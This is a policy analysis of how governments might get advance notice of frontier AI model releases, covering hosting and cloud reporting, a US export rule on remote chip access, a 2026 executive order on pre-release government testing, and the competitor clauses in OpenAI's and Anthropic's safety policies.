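Governments may find it easier to regulate the American and European companies that handle a Chinese model than its developer. No Western law seems to require Hugging Face to inform a government when a developer prepares to publish large weights. Such a duty might give governments a few hours' warning. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights are 1.4 terabytes and would take about three hours to upload at one gigabit per second. The warning could be longer if developers first placed the files in a private folder.

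A mandatory waiting period at the hosting site would give testers more time, but developers could easily avoid it. Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and anyone can distribute large files directly between computers. Developers that wanted to reach users on release day would have good reason to leave a site that made them wait, so the rule would mainly slow those willing to follow it.

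Cloud companies are a better source of information about models they plan to sell. A company that offers a model on the day of its release may have received the weights earlier so that its engineers could prepare. If cloud companies had to report early access, a government could get days or weeks of notice without requiring anything from the Chinese developer. The developer could respond by giving nobody early access, though this would make its launch less convenient.

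In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models with the potential for malicious cyber use. This would have given the government information earlier, during training, but only about developers that rented from American companies. The proposal does not seem to have become a final rule.

After a model's release, hosts can do more to limit its use, by adding filters or refusing customers, than to warn of the release. In Europe, a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own product can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the provider has broken the AI Act. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, also describes a new whistleblower tool. Someone working at a developer could use it to report a dangerous model before release, though the personal risk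 might be considerable for an employee in China.

### The US rule on remote computing

An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reaches Chinese developers through the chips they rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Many of them instead rented time on chips in Southeast Asian data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American AI chips during this period.

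The new rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it can also apply to chips a foreign data centre installed earlier, if the centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

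Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese entities. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

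None of this would stop the upload in the example, because the rule controls computing power and uploading files to Hugging Face takes little of it. But a licence application could give BIS information months before a release, because it would identify a data centre serving a Chinese customer and the scale of the service. Officials would learn that a developer had enough chips to train a large model, but not what the model could do or whether anyone would be able to download it. If BIS refused the licence and the customer moved elsewhere, officials would lose even that information.

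A developer could also do important work within the limit. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours on H800s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips. R1's main reinforcement learning used 512 chips, so it would fit under the limit. A developer might also rent smaller numbers of chips from several unlinked data centres, unless BIS told the suppliers that a licence was required.

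Chinese chips offer another way around the rule. According to 72news.ru, M4 runs efficiently on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on a system from Alibaba's chip unit. M4 launched only two weeks after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly have shaped its design. Its support for Chinese chips shows that MiniMax was already preparing to depend less on American technology. Tighter controls may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage those developers to train and run models where American officials have less information.

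The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these services. A company facing penalties for earlier rentals could cite BIS's previous position to contest that reading.

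The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes how the earlier rule had added export controls on the weights of advanced models. It exempted published weights, so it would not have covered an open-weight release even if BIS had enforced it.

### The case for and against restricting Chinese models

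Members of Congress have proposed both broad and narrow restrictions. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have kept Chinese models out of federal agencies, with some exceptions. No general ban seems to have become law by early December 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a continuing argument in Washington over whether to ban the models or only restrict them.

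Supporters of restrictions can point to weak safeguards and to companies that do not know what they are using. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports regulators' concern that businesses may take on risk through open-source software that contains Chinese AI. This can be hard to notice. In Japan, people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, which the government partly funded, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3. If someone found a serious flaw in V3, users of Rakuten's model might not realise that it affected them.

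Governments also worry about depending on foreign models. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* warns that Europe could lose cheap alternatives to American services if Beijing limited foreign access to China's best models. Virkkunen wants European models so that the EU does not have to rely on either country. Open weights reduce this danger somewhat, since existing copies keep working after the developer stops publishing new models, but they do not give users access to later models.

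The best argument against a broad ban is that it would affect the wrong people. A bank or a hospital would stop using a banned model and lose an inexpensive tool for finding flaws in its own systems, while a criminal could still download the model from a site abroad. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes the appeal of cheap models that users can modify, particularly in developing countries. Those users could continue despite an American ban, and other governments might prefer Chinese models to American ones that Washington can withhold.

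Narrow restrictions are easier to defend. A government can decide what runs on its own computers, and it can require testing before a hospital or power company connects a model to important systems. These rules reduce the harm that a flawed or manipulated model could do to its users, but they don't protect those users from an outsider who attacks them with the same model.

A ban would also remove one of the few incentives for an outside developer to give notice. A company that expects to lose the American market whatever it does has no commercial reason to tell American officials about its next model. Governments could instead let large cloud companies sell a model only if its developer had given notice before publishing the weights. Moonshot might meet this condition, because its licence for K3.1 Pro lets it seek payment from those companies. But a developer that earns nothing from foreign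 hosts could ignore the condition.

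## How outside releases affect developers that give notice

A developer that shows the US or British government an unreleased model takes on costs that its Chinese competitors avoid. This difference supports an argument against notice that only some developers give:

1. Notice costs a developer time or secrecy.
2. Outside developers do not pay that cost.
3. Outside developers release comparable models anyway.
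4. Notice therefore shifts the advantage to outside developers without reducing risk.

No one seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly pressed the point about cost in May 2026. After Kimi K3 came out in July, a columnist suggested that Chinese progress would help American companies argue against regulation. The conclusion includes a claim about competition and a claim about safety, and either could be true without the other.

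### Telling a government and waiting for it

A developer that tells a government about a model risks exposing confidential information. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the confidentiality terms before they share a model under Executive Order 14409, because the order provides for intellectual property protection but leaves the details to negotiation. The firm also warns that the choice of "trusted partners" could give some companies, but not others, early access to the best models.

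A developer that gives notice may also lose the freedom to show its model to anyone else. In May a technology industry source asked whether companies that gave Washington early access could still let allied countries run their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The worry proved reasonable in September, when the White House asked that new models be kept from UK AISI.

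Telling a government need not delay a release. A developer can hand over a model while its own staff are still testing it, and loses time only if the government takes longer than they do. If the government's window lasts n days and the developer's remaining work takes T days, the extra delay is

d = max(0, n − T)

Suppose an outside developer is four months (122 days) behind, which was Epoch AI's average for overall ability in May 2026. If the leader's release slips by d days and the outside developer's date stays the same, the lead shrinks to 122 − d days. The table shows the remaining lead for the three windows discussed in Washington that spring.

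| Government window | Lead left if the developer has no other work to do | Lead left if its own testing takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 108 days | 122 days |
| 30 days | 92 days | 122 days |
| 90 days | 32 days | 62 days |

A 90-day window could have used up nearly three quarters of the lead. A 30-day window would use up at most a quarter, and nothing if the developer needed a month for its own tests anyway. These figures exclude any further wait while trusted partners use the model. They may overstate the loss, because an outside developer that trains on the leader's outputs has to start later if the leader releases later.

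Developers have had longer delays for other reasons. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its own new safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. Ending notice to governments would not remove that delay.

Government restrictions on who may use a model can also put a developer at a greater disadvantage than the review window does. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. The White House did not examine OpenAI's wider distribution of GPT-5.5 as closely, although OpenAI and UK AISI had found that model almost as capable as Mythos. The immediate beneficiary was OpenAI, another American company that also gave notice.

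### The signing called off in May

Trump postponed the executive order on AI that he was due to sign on 21 May 2026, when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. The New York Times described the draft's window as 14 to 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

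Sacks had left his White House post in March but still had influence there. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and two other officials briefed him on the draft, and he initially signalled that he could accept it. He began raising concerns late the evening before the ceremony and called Trump the next morning without telling White House staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which relays reports from Politico and The Washington Post.

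Kahn, citing Politico, gives two of Sacks's objections. He feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but a later president could replace it. Sacks also had a recent reason to worry, because Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs the week before. The White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked Hassett.

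The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade Trump not to sign the AI order. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story, quotes Musk as saying that the report was false and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

The companies that already gave notice were more favourable. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane was broadly in favour. Many of the president's supporters wanted more than the draft offered. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had signed a letter that week asking Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

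Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable changes. The revised order cut the 90-day window to 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps prevailed on the delay but lost the larger dispute, since the order was otherwise practically the same and the voluntary system could still become mandatory.

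In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026) instead argues that the important change was the loss of government vetting. This seems to be a misreading, since the signed order still directs agencies to measure models' hacking abilities.

The dispute therefore shortened the wait by two thirds, while giving notice to the government remained about as voluntary as before. This suggests that the objection was more likely to the delay than to notice itself. Leading developers were already giving CAISI early access when Trump called off the signing.

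### How far China was the reason

Trump's main public reason for delaying the executive order was competition with China. He told reporters that the order "gets in the way" and that he did not want to do anything to harm the United States' lead over China. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him calling that lead "very substantial" and saying the order "could have been a blocker". AFP's account of Sacks's call also includes a warning that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China.

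Anonymous sources put less weight on China. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks hated the order too. Another source questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding security flaws. Both may have had their own interests in the dispute. But Sacks's reported fears about licensing and future administrations would apply even if China had no AI industry.

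Trump's remarks also differ from the argument that outside releases make partial notice ineffective. He was worried that the United States would give up a lead, and the public accounts do not report anyone objecting that Chinese developers could release equally dangerous models without review. A very substantial lead would weaken that objection. The further ahead American developers are, the longer others will take to release a comparable model, and the less American developers will lose from a month's delay.

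Chinese competition did not obviously change in the 12 days before Trump signed. He may have decided that 30 days was acceptable, or public opinion may have mattered more. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released the day after the cancelled signing, 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release, and 87% favoured a power to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

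### Kimi K3 as an argument against regulation

Outside developers also face some delays and duties. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, and Chinese companies must now register some exports. But outside developers do not have to wait for American agencies, and few could easily join an arrangement with them. Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign developer that submits a model to the NSA, an intelligence agency, may raise national security concerns in its own country.

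American open-weight developers, like Moonshot, do not have to give notice, because the August framework exempts their models. Companies such as OpenAI therefore face competitors in their own country that can release models without notice. If the exemption leads customers to prefer open models, American open-weight developers may benefit along with Chinese ones.

Kimi K3 appeared six weeks after Trump signed the order. Semafor reported a Bloomberg columnist's view that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies by strengthening their case against regulation. This prediction is weak evidence that any company used the release that way, and no American developer seems to have publicly cited K3 as a reason to stop giving notice.

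Moonshot's K3 supports the claim about competition better than the claim about safety. Its general ability was close to that of the best American models, so an American company could plausibly have lost some customers because of a delay. But K3 was far behind those models in hacking, the only ability covered by the executive order's test. If officials had dropped the review because of K3, they would have lost early access to models much more dangerous than K3.

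GLM-5.3 is a better example for critics of partial notice because it roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. But selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for four months when GLM-5.3 was released.

K3 also had little visible effect on American policy towards closed models. Officials finished their framework about two weeks after K3's launch and still asked for early access to the most cyber-capable American closed models. They may have exempted open-weight models partly because of K3, but the reported reasons were about open models in general.

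### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Outside releases could also affect American developers' safeguards on their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies that take competitors into account. These policies cover safety measures and decisions to delay a model but not notice to governments, so a company could weaken its safeguards and still show every model to CAISI.

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might change its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. The company tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model "High" if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards,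 OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that ability.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then change its requirements only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI introduced it.

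The last condition is easy to meet when the other model is open-weight. Users can train away that model's refusals, so almost any working filter on a closed model would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet. OpenAI's model might be more capable than the open one, or easier for someone without a large cluster of chips to use, and weaker safeguards would then add to the danger.

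Under the framework, rivals' models can also influence a release without OpenAI invoking this clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this separately. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, so outsiders should learn if rivals' models were decisive, but they could miss a smaller influence.

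In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework because of Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2025 clause is the latest public version.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says of the more ambitious industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

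Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is similar to the argument about partial notice. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

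The change was less sudden than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, nonetheless treats the change as abandoning a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

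An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. The table's last column shows how each would change if an outside developer with weak safeguards were close behind.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Effect of the outside developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | The commitment lapses |
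| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary | The commitment does not apply |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None |

One outside developer could therefore free Anthropic from both commitments to delay. But "highly capable" here refers only to models that could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. A Chinese model that excelled only at hacking would not affect these commitments. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, and the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

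Neither company is publicly known to have invoked its competitor provisions because of an outside model. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others proceed without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the following month, but Anthropic does not seem to have publicly changed that judgement. The February rewrite comes closest, but in it the company cited competition in general rather than any particular release. OpenAI has instead recently tightened its safeguards and slowed its releases.

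### Reasons to keep giving notice

The developers that give notice may reach dangerous abilities first. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute made a similar case to Kahn in May, calling Mythos the first model to pose significant national security threats and predicting that others would follow. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An official who relied on a Chinese release to learn about such an ability would probably have found out months later.

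This reply is weaker for abilities in which outside developers already match the leaders, such as finding software flaws, according to Z.ai's own figures. It also depends on the leaders staying ahead.

Notice can help even when outside developers soon catch up. The officials who drafted the May order wanted agencies to find weaknesses before hackers or foreign governments could exploit them. A hospital that repairs a flaw in June is protected in October from attacks that exploit it, whichever developer's model is used. But most of that benefit comes from giving defenders access, not from notifying the government. If the government learns about a new ability and warns nobody, the risk stays the same.

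Developers also gain something from government testing. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information needed to judge a threat, while the NSA does. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model themselves. A developer could learn from such a test how a hostile intelligence service might use its model, if officials share what they find.

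The order's other programmes offer further benefits. Ropes & Gray expects the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws to give them useful information, though it warns that courts might later demand some of what participants share. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that the classified tests may influence what agencies buy. A company that wants government contracts would then have a commercial reason to take part.

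The order does not prevent a developer from leaving. binarybreakaway thinks the programme would be "dead on arrival" if companies opted out, and considers opting out understandable for Anthropic in particular, given its dispute with the Pentagon. No participating developer seems to have left because of an outside release, perhaps because Ropes & Gray is right to expect informal pressure on companies that stay out. A departure would unsettle the arrangement more than another Chinese release would, because the remaining American companies would be giving notice while a direct competitor under the same laws and with the same customers did not.
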